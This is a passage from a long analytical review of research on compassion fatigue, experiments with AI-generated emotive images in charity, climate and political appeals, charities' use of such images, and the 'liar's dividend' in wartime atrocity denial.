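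They tested this with 120 students in North Carolina, who saw pictures of one or eight children from Darfur, a region of Sudan at war. Half the students knew that they would later have to say how much they would donate. Students who had heard nothing about a donation felt more compassion for eight children than for one. Those who expected the question felt slightly less for eight, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. In a second experiment, 60 students moved a slider for a minute to show how upset they felt. Those who saw more children were less upset, but only if they had described themselves as good at controlling their emotions. In a third, the effect appeared when the researchers told people to suppress their feelings, but not when people were told to let themselves feel them.

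The theory is attractive because it implies that people can choose to care more. But Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues (2022), in *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, repeated the first experiment with 1,177 Americans and got a different result. Participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one, by about 0.28 standard deviations, whether or not they had been warned about a donation. Their hypothetical donations did not differ reliably.

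The replication also exposed a flaw in the method. Of the participants who had heard nothing about a donation, 59 percent expected a request anyway, presumably because pictures of suffering African children usually come with one. Only 67 percent of those told to expect a request did so. The two groups' expectations were therefore too similar for the comparison to show much about whether people hold back their feelings to save money.

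Slovic and Västfjäll, who both prefer the rival explanation, co-wrote the replication. Their result doesn't support that explanation either, because it predicts less feeling for eight children and the replication found more. That leaves the experiments on suppression and emotional control, which had small samples.

### Seeing several appeals together

In most of these experiments, each participant saw one appeal. Someone who sees only four hungry children has no way to judge whether four is few or many. Meier cites an experiment in which people were willing to give twice as much to save 200 polar bears as to save 100, but only when they could compare the two. People who saw only one of the numbers gave the same amount whichever it was.

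Garinther, Arrow and Razavi (2021), in *Victim Number Effects in Charitable Giving*, ran three online experiments with 1,348 people, who each responded to several appeals. Participants gave more to larger groups, whether they saw the appeals side by side or one after another. The 107 students in Västfjäll's experiment also saw appeals for different numbers of children, but they gave less for eight. Butts and colleagues excluded comparisons between appeals seen by the same person from their meta-analysis, though they acknowledged that people don't usually decide what to give after seeing one appeal in isolation.

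Real donations fit the newer experiments better. *The Compassion Fade Effect* (Meier, 2025) analysed nearly 30,000 campaigns on the fundraising website GoFundMe, where visitors see many campaigns in a grid. Each additional person in a campaign's main picture was associated with about $25 more in donations, on an average of about $3,500, and donations peaked at six people. The difference is tiny, and the number of people pictured was not randomly assigned. A picture of six people may show a popular football team, and many donors are friends who never look at another campaign. Still, a large advantage for single victims should have left some sign in the data.

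Journalists have also tried to use the supposed advantage. Nicholas Kristof, a *New York Times* columnist who had read the psychology, often built columns around one or two people. European Journalism Observatory's *Compassion fatigue and the elusive quest for journalistic impact* describes a study of a year of his columns, in which focusing on individuals did not reliably increase readers' responses online. Readers responded more to stories set in North America and to subjects that Americans were already arguing about. But Kristof's regular readers may already have cared, and clicks are a crude measure of concern.

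On balance, people are clearly insensitive to numbers, in that they don't give eight times as much to help eight children as to help one. It is much less certain that adding victims to a picture makes people give less in total, and this effect is least likely where people see many appeals together, as on social media.

### Sontag, Moeller and their critics

The claim that repetition wears out compassion is famous mostly because of the American critic Susan Sontag. In *On Photography* (1977), she argued that humanitarian photographers had produced so many pictures of suffering over the previous thirty years that they had deadened the public's conscience. She thought pictures shock because they are new, and that people become passive as the pictures grow familiar.

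Sontag came to doubt this. *Representing Contemporary War* (2003), a review essay, contrasts her confident claims of 1977 with *Regarding the Pain of Others* (2003), in which she denied that the quantity of pictures hardens people and wrote that "it is passivity that dulls feeling". By then she thought Americans and Europeans had stopped paying attention to the war in Bosnia because their leaders kept saying that nothing could be done, not because they had seen too much of Sarajevo.

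If quantity dulls feeling, the remedy is to publish fewer pictures, but if passivity does, even a hundred pictures may do no harm provided that viewers can act on them. The Congo campaign gives some support to Sontag's later view, that passivity is the cause, since the photographs had more effect once the Harrises could offer audiences a movement to join. But Sontag argued as a critic, from observation and history, and neither of her books settles the matter.

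In *Compassion Fatigue*, Moeller (1999) blamed the American news media, arguing that formulaic coverage, sensational language and increasingly hideous pictures make it harder and harder to feel anything. In a passage that Gabbert quotes, Moeller wrote that "the troubles blur" and "crises become one crisis". Moeller objected to sameness and exaggeration as much as quantity. A reader who sees similar starving children in reports from Ethiopia, Somalia and Sudan may remember only that Africa is always starving, whereas three reports that explained three different wars might not blur together.

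The critic David Campbell has called compassion fatigue a myth. *Compassionate Horror or Compassion Fatigue?* (2020), a focus-group study of war photographs, cites Campbell in observing that scholars have theorised about desensitisation but seldom studied real audiences. Conscientious Photography Magazine's *Feeling the Pain of Others* (2025) disputes the common argument that photographs must have lost their power because wars and famines continue despite all the pictures of them. The argument is a bad one, because millions of people can be moved by a picture of a war they have no means of stopping.

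Another difficulty is that people who have gone numb and people who are too upset to look can both scroll past a distressing picture. *Mindfulness and media-driven prosociality* notes that some researchers think people still care but feel helpless, and so avoid such pictures to protect themselves. An experiment that makes everyone look would find a strong response in people who usually avoid these pictures, and so would miss the avoidance that worries charities.

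### Experiments on repeated exposure

*Neural Correlates of Empathy with Pain Show Habituation Effects* (Preis, Kröner-Herwig and colleagues, 2015), a brain-scanning study, provides the most direct evidence of habituation. Over about 45 minutes, 62 students viewed pictures of hands, some with a metal rod pressing painfully on a finger. Several brain regions responded less to the painful pictures as the session went on, including parts of the insula, which is active both when people are in pain and when they see others in pain. The students' ratings of how much pain the person felt did not reliably change.

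The students seem to have gone on believing that the rod hurt while reacting to it less. Boredom may explain the weaker reaction, since they spent forty-five minutes looking at nearly identical pictures of strangers' fingers, with no faces or stories. Nobody asked them to help, and a weaker reaction does not necessarily mean a weaker commitment to helping. The researchers also suggest that habituation can be useful, for instance to health workers, who need to stay calm to treat patients.

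Other short experiments give mixed results. In Västfjäll's experiment, 107 students gave more and had stronger positive feelings in response to the appeals they saw early in the session. In *The influence of sexual prejudice and gender on trait and state-level empathy*, participants read a series of short descriptions of people, and their empathy ratings did not fall from the first quarter of the session to the last. Those descriptions had no pictures and may not have aroused much emotion to begin with.

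Few experiments last longer than a single session. *Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others* (Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues, 2021) reports a four-week trial in which 57 adults every day looked at a photograph of a suffering person and listened to that person's story. One group also meditated on compassion, another took a fake hormone spray, and a third group, of 18 people, did nothing else. Afterwards, the meditators showed a stronger response to suffering people than the third group did in a brain region associated with positive feeling.

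The trial was designed to test meditation, and every group saw pictures, so it cannot isolate the pictures' effect. The researchers note that a month of daily exposure might dull people's emotions or make them fonder of familiar faces. Each participant saw only 12 of the 24 people during the month, so a repeat of the trial with a few hundred participants could test this by comparing gifts to the familiar 12 with gifts to the other 12.

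Surveys that follow the same people for longer are even rarer. Thomas and colleagues found that solidarity with refugees declined over a year, but they did not count how many distressing pictures people had seen. The drop in Swedish donations in the weeks after the Alan Kurdi photograph shows the response to one picture wearing off. This is different from compassion fatigue, which would mean that the next such picture raised less money because of the ones before it.

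There is very little evidence of compassion fatigue in ordinary audiences. Some short-term habituation is likely, as with almost anything people see repeatedly. It is unknown whether this lasts until the next day or makes anyone care less about famine.

### More pictures, more concern?

Image generators make this gap in the evidence matter more, because campaigners can now produce as many emotive images as they like. More pictures may increase total concern, because each one reaches somebody the others missed. Alternatively, people may respond less to each picture as the number grows, until total concern stops rising or even falls.

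The total response can keep growing even if each new picture gets a weaker response than the last. Suppose a charity's first appeal raises £100 and each later one raises 10 percent less than the one before. Ten appeals raise about £651 and fifty raise about £995, so the last forty add only about £344, but they still increase the total. In experiments where people divided money among charities or campaigns, offering more options likewise increased the total given, though each added option increased it by less.

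An extra picture reduces total donations only if it costs other appeals more than it raises. That could happen if people respond by blocking charities' messages, cancelling monthly gifts or avoiding the news. The charity that sent the picture might not notice. If the picture raises £50 for that charity and costs others £60, the sender still gains. Every charity has the same reason to send one more, so restraint by a single charity would achieve little.

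A trial could decide between the predictions. A platform or a group of charities would randomly assign people to see one, ten or fifty emotive images a month for six months, each of a different victim, and then show everyone the same new appeal. If people who had seen fifty responded less to that appeal, that would be evidence of fatigue. Comparing each group's total giving to all causes over the six months would show whether the extra images had done more good than harm. The researchers would also need to measure support for aid, since donors can run out of money without changing their minds. They would have to keep people who blocked the images in the analysis, because otherwise the results would cover only people willing to keep looking.

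The same trial could test Sontag's and Moeller's explanations. If passivity dulls feeling, as Sontag argues, people who can do something useful after each picture should stay responsive for longer than people who can't. If Moeller is right that the cause is formulaic coverage, fifty similar pictures should dull feeling faster than fifty varied ones.

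## Experiments with AI-generated pictures

Almost every picture in the experiments so far was a photograph. Those results apply to AI-generated images only if people respond to both kinds of picture in much the same way. Some researchers have compared the feelings that photographs and generated pictures arouse. Others have measured how generated pictures affect attitudes or donations, or have varied only what people believe about a picture's origin.

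### Do generated pictures arouse the same feelings?

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Generate Affective Images* (Behnke, Kłoskowski and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison, tested 847 generated pictures on 2,470 people in 58 countries. The researchers were psychologists who wanted new pictures for laboratory research on emotion. For their first study, they had a chatbot describe photographs that psychologists already use to arouse emotion, and fed the descriptions to image generators such as Midjourney. Each of 589 participants looked at 12 photographs and 12 generated counterparts, for four seconds each, and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they felt various emotions.

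On average, the generated pictures scored 4.75 for the emotion they were meant to arouse, and the photographs scored 4.67. The results varied by emotion.

| Intended emotion | Generated pictures | Photographs | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amusement | 5.08 | 4.53 | +0.29 |
| Awe | 4.97 | 4.59 | +0.20 |
| Nurturant love | 4.70 | 4.39 | +0.15 |
| Fear | 4.76 | 4.66 | +0.05 |
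| Sadness | 4.96 | 5.17 | −0.10 |
| Anger | 4.80 | 5.06 | −0.14 |
| Disgust | 5.10 | 5.39 | −0.14 |

Generated pictures were slightly worse at arousing sadness and anger, the feelings that atrocity pictures rely on. They were slightly better at arousing nurturant love, the tenderness people feel towards a child, which may matter more to a charity. The shortfalls in sadness and anger are hard to notice. When participants compared two pictures side by side and called one a little sadder, their earlier sadness ratings for the two differed by about 0.33 points on average, while the generated pictures fell short on sadness by only 0.20.

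Behnke and colleagues think safety filters are the likely cause. Early in the project, the generators would not produce even pictures of street fights or cruelty to animals. The researchers also found it hard to generate faces that were not attractive, and an attractive face could make a picture of famine look false.

The team discarded or corrected many pictures before testing them, so the results apply to generated pictures that people have selected carefully, as a campaigner would. In a news report by Dolan (2026), *AI can generate images that are just as effective*, Behnke says that such images "are already powerful enough to influence how people feel". The study supports that, but viewers saw the pictures without an appeal or a sender, so it could not test whether they would distrust the source or refuse the request.

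### Realistic disasters and climate action

Adding a sender and a request to a picture makes a large difference to its effect. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* (Bünzli and Eppler, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,580 people in the US. All participants read a call for climate action, and some also saw an AI-generated picture of a disaster. All participants then rated their fear, sadness, guilt and despair, how much they felt the message threatened their freedom, and their reactance (anger and counter-arguing). Finally, they rated from 1 to 7 how willing they were to make personal sacrifices for the climate.

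The first experiment used pictures of flooded cities. Willingness averaged 4.2 among people who saw only the text, 4.6 among those who also saw a schematic picture, and 4.5 among those who also saw a realistic one. Only the increase with the schematic picture came close to being reliable, and its statistical significance depended on whether the analysis adjusted for factors such as age and politics.

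Bünzli and Eppler report that the realistic picture aroused more emotion than the schematic one but also made people feel more pressured. It raised emotion by 1.05 points, and each point of emotion went with 0.43 points more willingness. It also raised the sense of threatened freedom by 0.83 points. Each point of that went with 0.54 points more reactance, and each point of reactance with 0.70 points less willingness. Multiplying these links gives a rough estimate of 0.45 points more willingness through emotion and 0.31 points less through threatened freedom and reactance.

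Emotion: 1.05 × 0.43 ≈ +0.45

Resistance: 0.83 × 0.54 × (−0.70) ≈ −0.31

Resistance therefore cancelled about two-thirds of the apparent gain from emotion, but less than a tenth with the schematic picture. As in Dickert and colleagues' experiments on giving, only the pictures were randomly assigned, so the later links in the chain are correlations.

The second experiment replaced the floods with wildfires, hurricanes and coastal flooding. Realistic pictures again raised emotion and resistance, and no version of the message made a reliable difference to willingness. This time the schematic pictures also made people feel pressured, though less than the realistic ones did. The evidence for preferring schematic pictures is therefore weak, and Bünzli and Eppler call the advice tentative.

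### Who suspected the picture?

The third experiment, with 1,494 people, reused the realistic pictures. One group saw only the text, a second saw the text and a picture, and a third saw the same picture with a label saying AI had created it. Bünzli and Eppler asked the second group where they thought the picture came from, and divided them by their answers. The middle three columns of the table give the difference from text alone.

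| Group | Emotion | Threat to freedom | Trust in the sender | Willingness to make sacrifices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | | | | 4.8 |
| Took the picture for a photograph | +1.07 | +0.33 | No reliable change | 4.9 |
| Suspected AI or were unsure | +1.10 | +0.68 | −0.62 | 4.3 |
| Saw the AI-origin label | +1.11 | +0.60 | −0.60 | 4.6 |

The picture aroused the same amount of emotion whatever people believed about its origin. But those who suspected or knew that it was AI-generated felt about twice as much pressure and trusted the sender less.

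Suspicion may not have caused the difference in willingness between 4.9 and 4.3, because participants were not randomly assigned to be suspicious. People who dislike climate policy may be quicker to doubt an alarming picture of a flood, and they would have been less willing to make sacrifices even without seeing it. Bünzli and Eppler adjusted for age, gender and political orientation, which only partly addresses this problem.

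The problem looks serious from the researchers' own figures. Among people who suspected AI, the gain through emotion was about 0.35 points, and the losses through reactance and distrust were 0.24 and 0.17. Together these predict a fall in willingness of about 0.06 points, but willingness in this group was 0.5 points lower than with text alone. Either suspicion works mainly through a reaction the researchers did not measure, or much of the gap existed before anyone saw a picture.

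A fairer comparison is between everyone who saw the unlabelled picture, whatever they believed about it, and those who saw only the text. If the three groups were about the same size at the start, roughly 360 people suspected AI or were unsure, and 148 took the picture for a photograph. Their combined average willingness was then about 4.5, or 0.3 points (nearly 0.2 standard deviations) below text alone. Chance would rarely produce that difference, so the picture probably reduced willingness somewhat in this experiment. But in the first experiment the difference was 0.3 points in the other direction, and in the second, which used the same pictures as the third, there was no reliable difference. Only the third included a question about where the picture came from. Such a question can put people on guard if it comes before the questions about attitudes.

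The same calculation weakens Bünzli and Eppler's claim that a generated picture does most harm when people suspect its origin and the sender has not disclosed it. They compare only the suspicious people in the unlabelled group with everyone in the labelled group, some of whom would have taken the picture for a photograph without the label. The unlabelled picture averaged about 4.5 across everyone who saw it, and the labelled one averaged 4.6.

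None of the experiments included a real photograph of a disaster, so they cannot show that generated pictures are less persuasive than photographs. A photograph of a flooded street might have made people feel pressured too. Most participants also seemed to know about the harms of climate change already, so they had little to learn from a frightening picture.

Pictures of something desirable may work better. Bünzli and Eppler cite a 2024 paper by Dubey and colleagues in which AI-generated pictures of car-free American cities increased support for sustainable policies. A picture of a street full of trees shows viewers what they would get for giving up some parking and gives them less reason to feel threatened. Bünzli and Eppler also cite research in which people generated their own pictures of places they knew under floodwater. These participants reported sadness, reflection and curiosity,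 and showed no sign of the reactance that a campaign's picture provokes. That fits the theory that people resist the sender's attempt to persuade them more than they resist the picture itself.

### Invented victims in charity appeals

Viewers can fear a future flood without believing that a picture of it is a photograph, but their pity for a particular child may depend more on whether the child exists. Arango, Singaraju and Niininen (2023) tested this in *Consumer Responses to AI-Generated Charitable Giving Ads*, which reports three experiments with children's faces generated by a neural network. People who knew that a face was not real intended to give less, reported less empathy and expected to feel less guilt if they refused.

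People seem to withhold some sympathy once they know that the person in a picture isn't real, which begins to answer a question that the theory of mental imagery left open. This effect was smaller when the charity made an ethical motive for using AI clear. Under extraordinary circumstances, participants found generated pictures acceptable and responded to them much as they did to real ones.

Stating an intention to give commits people to nothing, so an experiment with money is more informative. Baek, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Effect of disclosing AI-generated content on prosocial advertising evaluation*, showed 180 Americans an appeal for the conservation charity WWF with a picture generated by DALL·E 3. Half were told that AI had generated the picture, and the other half were told, falsely, that a professional wildlife photographer had taken it. Each participant then decided how much of a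 possible $2 bonus to donate, knowing that only some of them would receive the bonus. Those told about AI chose to donate $1.20 on average, and those told about the photographer chose to donate $1.61.

Everyone saw the same picture, so the difference in donations must come from the credit line or from chance. The photographer credit may have raised donations by suggesting skill and effort in the field, the AI credit may have lowered them, or both. A third group with no credit line would have helped separate these effects.

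The published standard deviations for both groups are also impossible. Gifts between $0 and $2 that average $1.61 cannot have a standard deviation above about $0.80, but Baek and colleagues report $1.35. A simple misprint is unlikely, because the paper's significance test roughly matches the impossible figures. Until somebody explains them, the result is weak evidence that disclosure costs a charity a quarter of its income, although other studies found an effect in the same direction. In an earlier experiment by Baek and colleagues with 226 people, adding an AI disclosure to an appeal lowered its credibility from 4.19 to 3.56 on a 7-point scale.

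Newer work suggests that donors react to the charity's perceived motives. *Mitigating the Negative Effect of AI Disclosure on Donation Behavior* (2026), a dataset from Jinan University in China, covers four studies. In the first two, people were less willing to donate when a charity disclosed that AI, rather than a person, had designed its appeal, and a stronger impression of manipulative intent explained the difference. The difference was smaller when the charity said it used AI to save on promotion and administration. Donors have a reason to approve of the picture if they learn that the saving leaves more money for food.

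All these studies told participants that the pictures were AI-generated. A generated picture could also fail for other reasons. *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose* (Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2025) had 344 people talk to a chatbot about donating to charity, with or without emotional pictures. People gave more and felt more empathy without the pictures. The pictures did not affect how much people trusted the chatbot, so distrust does not explain the result. They may have distracted people from the conversation or seemed excessive beside it. Experiments with photographs also found that a picture often adds little to an appeal, so it may not have mattered that these pictures were AI-generated.

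### Arguments, political posts and news

Using pictures to persuade is harder in political argument, because some viewers reject the claim the pictures support. For *Assessing the Persuasive Effect of AI-Generated Image Support of Arguments*, Quadras, Stede and Wachsmuth (2026) used AI to write arguments on five controversial topics and make pictures for them. In one study, participants chose the picture that best matched each argument. In the next, participants judged the arguments with and without the chosen pictures. The pictures seemed to make some arguments more effective, but the results varied by topic.

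Quadras and colleagues measured how persuasive the arguments seemed, not whether anyone changed their mind. A reader can think a picture strengthens the case for a policy and still oppose the policy as firmly as before. Choosing pictures for how well they match the argument is also a milder form of selection than a campaign would use. A campaign would keep the picture that moved opinion most, which might be a different one.

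Using generated pictures may harm senders even when their argument is sound. *Detection and Spill-Over Effects of AI-Generated Images in Political Messages* describes two experiments with 890 German speakers, who saw posts from fictional non-governmental organisations. The posts contained real photographs, unlabelled generated pictures or labelled ones. Participants in the first experiment, mostly young and highly educated, were good at spotting the generated pictures. In the second, whose sample was closer to the general population, the average participant struggled to identify them without a label.

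Labels helped people recognise generated pictures, but they also reduced the credibility of the message and its sender among people on the far left and far right. A refugee campaign group might accept losing some trust on the far right, where it had little to begin with, but it would have more reason to worry about the far left, where many of its supporters may be.

The experiments also varied how much a picture looked like evidence of a particular event, but this made no difference to how people reacted to generated pictures. The result is surprising because a fake record of an event seems worse than a generated illustration of a general problem. It also counts against the idea that disclosure should matter more for pictures of particular victims than for pictures of future floods. However, the organisations were fictional, which may have given participants too little reason to care whether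 the events had happened.

In an experiment with 1,171 people, *Perceived Legitimacy Matters* (Li and Lu, 2026) found that AI-generated news images also lowered trust in news organisations compared with real photographs, whatever the organisation said about its use of AI. People were more forgiving when the stated reason was protecting victims' privacy than when it was saving money. The Jinan studies, however, found that saving money was a good excuse for a charity. The difference makes sense if people consider who benefits, because a charity's savings can go to the people it helps, while a news organisation's may go to its owners.

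Lower trust does not always change what readers do. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a closely matched generated picture. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little, perhaps because participants were poor at remembering where the picture had come from.

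### Pictures compared with text

AI also generates text, which may be more persuasive than pictures. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body based in Switzerland, conducted a meta-analysis of AI-generated misinformation, covering 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, the analysis found that participants in more recent studies rated AI-generated text as more accurate and credible than those in earlier studies did, and that scepticism towards visual misinformation had grown.

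Valenzuela and Herasimenka, who both work with the panel, conclude in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (2026) that the most immediate and persuasive risk from generative AI comes from text. They argue that crude fakes have taught people to doubt pictures, while people now consult chatbots every day and find them hard to distrust.

There is good evidence that AI-generated text can change attitudes. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a trial with 1,601 Americans in which AI-written messages shifted views on public policies by 9.74 percentage points on average. None of the experiments with AI-generated pictures clearly shows an effect that large. The best result in Bünzli and Eppler's experiments, for the schematic flood, was 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 7, or about 7 percent of the scale's length.

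These numbers measure different things, however. The written messages were compared with no message at all, and they covered policies on which many people have no settled view, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The flood pictures were tested as an addition to a written appeal, on one of the most familiar issues in American politics. A fair test would present the same claim to some people as text, to others as a picture with a short caption, and to others as both.

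The panel's trend is also uncertain, because twenty-four publications leave few studies for each medium once the analysis divides them by year. The newer studies also used different pictures from the older ones, so a fall in credibility could reflect the choice of pictures as well as a change in the public. Most importantly, more scepticism does not mean that people are better at telling fakes from photographs. Das found that people are much worse at identifying pictures from recent generators than from early ones. If people doubt more pictures but identify fewer of the fakes, they must also be doubting more real photographs.

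Suppose viewers once believed 90 percent of real photographs and 60 percent of fakes, and now believe 60 percent of real photographs and 50 percent of fakes. In this invented example, a study that measured only belief in fakes would show a 10-point improvement. But viewers would have become worse at telling the two apart, and belief in real photographs, including those from honest charities, would have fallen by 30 points. Studies therefore need to measure how misinformation affects trust in real pictures as well as belief in fakes.

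### Is credibility the right measure?

Credibility is a sensible measure for a fake news report, which does its damage by making people believe something false, but a poorer one for a picture that works by arousing feeling. A viewer has no good way to say whether a picture of Miami under water in 2080 is accurate, but may still be frightened by it. In Bünzli and Eppler's third experiment, people who knew that a picture was AI-generated felt as much fear, sadness, guilt and despair as people who took it for a photograph.

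A picture can also change people's attitudes when they don't fully believe it. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study by Michael Hameleers and colleagues in which more than 3,000 people in the US and the Netherlands watched genuine or manipulated videos of politicians. One manipulated video made Nancy Pelosi appear to sympathise with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. Another made Sybrand Buma, a moderate Dutch politician, appear to attack immigrants.

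Participants found the manipulated videos much less believable than the genuine ones, but those who watched the manipulated videos still thought less of the politicians. Ratings fell most among the politicians' own supporters, who had thought more highly of them to begin with. A fact-check further reduced belief in the videos but did not restore the politicians' ratings. Researchers who measured only credibility would therefore have missed the harm.

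Some of the fall in ratings may come from partial belief. A viewer who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a video is real, and who would lower a politician's rating by 5 points if it were, has a reason to lower it by 1 point. Some of the fall may also come from disgust that lingers after belief has gone. The fact-check's failure to raise the ratings suggests that lingering disgust played a part, since they should otherwise have recovered somewhat as belief fell.

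Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week, and the videos did not change wider political beliefs, such as American viewers' opinions of the riot. The researchers used voice actors and chose speeches so out of character that viewers had good reason to doubt them. Videos of famous people may also be a poor guide to the effects of still pictures of unknown children, because viewers already know a lot about Pelosi and nothing about a child in a clinic.

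Credibility still matters when a picture is used to ask for something. In Baek and colleagues' experiments, appeals that people found less credible also received less money, and Bünzli and Eppler's participants were less willing to make sacrifices for a sender they distrusted. Those experiments measured trust in the appeal or its sender, which can fall even if people agree about what the picture shows. For example, donors may wonder why a charity used an invented child instead of a real one, even if it truthfully labels the picture as an illustration.

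Researchers therefore need to measure trust in the sender separately from belief about the picture, and some are moving in this direction. ZeMKI (2025), a media research centre at the University of Bremen, announced a survey experiment with around 1,000 Germans on how AI-generated pictures in political advertisements affect credibility, emotion and political mobilisation.

### Do results from older generators still hold?

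Behnke and colleagues generated their pictures between April 2024 and August 2025 and saw the software improve noticeably in that time. Bünzli and Eppler's realistic pictures had the dramatic lighting that was typical of Midjourney when they collected their data, and they warn that the pictures may no longer look fully photorealistic. The manipulated videos of Pelosi and Buma date from 2021. Better generators will affect some of these findings much more than others.

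Findings that depend on viewers noticing something odd are the most likely to change. About 29 percent of the people who saw Bünzli and Eppler's unlabelled picture took it for a photograph. If a newer generator raised that to 80 percent, and if people who believed the picture always averaged 4.9 and the others 4.3, average willingness would be:

(0.8 × 4.9) + (0.2 × 4.3) ≈ 4.8

A more convincing picture would remove the harm, but it would still do no better than the text alone. This estimate may overstate the benefit, because it assumes that people who now doubt such pictures would become as willing as those who already believe them. If the doubters were less willing to begin with, a more convincing picture would help less.

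Findings about disclosure should stay valid for longer. Baek and colleagues gave both groups the same picture and varied only the credit line, so a better picture would not remove the difference in what people believed. Knowing that a child does not exist should reduce sympathy whether or not the face has visible flaws. A better picture might even increase the penalty for disclosure, if donors resent a convincing invented animal more than an obvious one.

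Generated pictures are slightly worse at arousing sadness and anger, but this may not last, since it seems to come from rules about what the software may produce. Behnke and colleagues report that newer, less restrictive models could make scenes that earlier ones had blocked, and that their most recent pictures aroused strong disgust.

In another experiment by Baek and colleagues, with 360 people, the line about AI lowered an appeal's credibility by about 1.4 points among people who thought of AI as machine-like and by 0.6 among those who thought of it as more human-like. The loss of credibility therefore seems to depend partly on what people think AI is. Those opinions could soften as people grow used to generated pictures, or harden if a few charities are caught inventing victims.

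## AI-generated pictures in use by charities, campaigns and states at war

In October 2025 a *Guardian* investigation found that aid agencies were increasingly using AI-generated pictures of extreme poverty, children and survivors of sexual violence. Governments, parties and activists use generated pictures too. The evidence about these uses is more limited than the evidence from experiments. There is often a count of how many people shared a picture, and sometimes there are signs of whether people believed it, but there is hardly ever a record of whether it changed their attitudes or how much they gave.

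### Charities

*Artificial Authenticity*, a March 2026 report by researchers at the University of East Anglia, covers 171 AI-generated pictures from 17 organisations, including Amnesty International, Plan International and the World Health Organization. Nearly 70 percent of the pictures imitated photographs. Poverty was the most common theme, with 51 pictures, many of them of children, followed by the environment with 35 and human rights with 32.

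Captions on 85 percent of the pictures disclosed the use of AI. The share across all charities is probably lower, because a labelled picture is easier to find than an unlabelled one that passes for a photograph. Emma Bracegirdle, who runs a filmmaking agency, asked charity communications teams about their own practice. In *Charities Are Using AI Images. Most Haven't Told Anyone*, Bracegirdle (2026) reports that smaller organisations in particular were using AI-generated pictures regularly. She thinks the *Guardian* had found only a small fraction of them.

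The East Anglia researchers also sorted more than 400 public comments on the pictures. Of these, 141 were about authenticity or the ethics of AI, 122 criticised the pictures' technical quality, and only 80, less than a fifth, engaged with the cause. Critics of WWF Denmark called it "ecocidal" to promote sustainability with software that uses so much energy, an objection that had nothing to do with deception and that labelling the pictures could not have answered.

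The study counted no comments on ordinary photographs, so it cannot establish the claim in the university's announcement that the cause "effectively disappears from the conversation" when charities use AI. People who comment on a charity's photographs may also ignore the cause and complain about executives' pay. Few viewers comment, and some who felt moved may have donated without writing anything, but the study did not measure donations.

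It is also weak evidence about labels and styles. *Artificial authenticity* (2026), a summary by Bond, the British network of aid organisations, says that labelling "did not help much" and that stylised pictures tend to be better received than photorealistic ones. But charities chose which pictures to label and which to stylise, so the pictures also differed in subject and audience. The disclosure experiments, which assigned labels at random, are better evidence.

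A survey can reach people who never comment. In November 2026, Civil Society's *Public mostly opposed to charities using AI for personalised appeals, survey finds* reported the results of a YouGov poll of 2,097 UK adults. The table shows some of the results, along with one figure from YouGov's *Bots for good?*.

| Use of AI by a charity | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional stories or images showing the types of people it helps | 69% | 12% |
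| Videos with AI-generated content | 58% | 16% |
| Stories based on real people's experiences, checked by a person | 44% | 31% |
| Summaries of research for staff and volunteers | 32% | 42% |

Opposition was 25 points higher for fictional beneficiaries than for stories based on real ones, which suggests that many people object to invented beneficiaries as well as to the use of AI. Some of the gap may come from the promise that a person would check the real stories. The question about fictional beneficiaries also covered stories and images together, so it does not measure opposition to images alone. People who disapprove of a practice in a survey may still give when they see the appeal.

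### The case for an invented victim

The best argument for AI-generated pictures is that they don't expose a real person. A photograph of a rape survivor or a child refugee can stay online for decades, where neighbours, employers or attackers may find it. Being photographed can also bring the trauma back. Consent is a doubtful safeguard when the person asking works for the organisation that provides the food, because people may feel unable to refuse.

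According to the East Anglia researchers, some commenters welcomed AI for this reason, but donors often rejected the pictures because they wanted an "authentic witness". If so, donors are asking victims to give up their privacy so that donors can feel sure of their own sympathy, and charities have good reason to refuse. However, the researchers studied comments, so they could not know how many of the objectors were donors.

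The argument is much stronger for survivors of violence than for poverty in general, the most common subject in the collection. It also supports only the avoidance of real faces, which a charity can achieve with a drawing or a photograph taken from behind. The experiments give little support to the idea that a lifelike face raises more money, since adding a child's photograph to an appeal made no reliable difference to the average gift.

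An AI-generated face can also wrong people other than the person it replaces. Civil Society's *Rise in AI 'poverty porn' hurting charity sector, research warns* (2026) quotes a complaint in the East Anglia report that AI was recreating "harmful tropes associated with poverty, race and vulnerability".

### Minab and the liar's dividend

In war, falsely calling a real picture fake can matter as much as circulating a fake one. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, including at least 110 schoolchildren. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Alimardani and Rigot (2026), reports that some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora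 immediately called the photograph AI-generated. Investigators later confirmed that it was real.

In July an interviewer told President Trump that images from the school showed fragments of what appeared to be US Tomahawk missiles, and asked whether old intelligence or a mistake could have led to the strike. Trump agreed this was possible, then added that "it's also possible that those images that you have are AI generated", according to the Senate Democrats' transcript (2026).

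The *liar's dividend* is the advantage a wrongdoer gains when people can dismiss real evidence as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term in 2018. It works because the doubt is partly reasonable, as some invented numbers can show. Suppose a viewer thinks it equally likely that a US missile did or did not hit the school, and then sees a photograph of the fragments. If a US missile did hit it, the chance that such a photograph would appear is 90 percent. If not, the photograph must be fake or misleading, and when fakes were hard to make, the chance of one appearing was 5 percent. The viewer should now believe in US responsibility with a probability of:

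0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05) ≈ 95 percent

If generators raise the chance of a fake to 45 percent, the same photograph supports a weaker conclusion:

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.45) ≈ 67 percent

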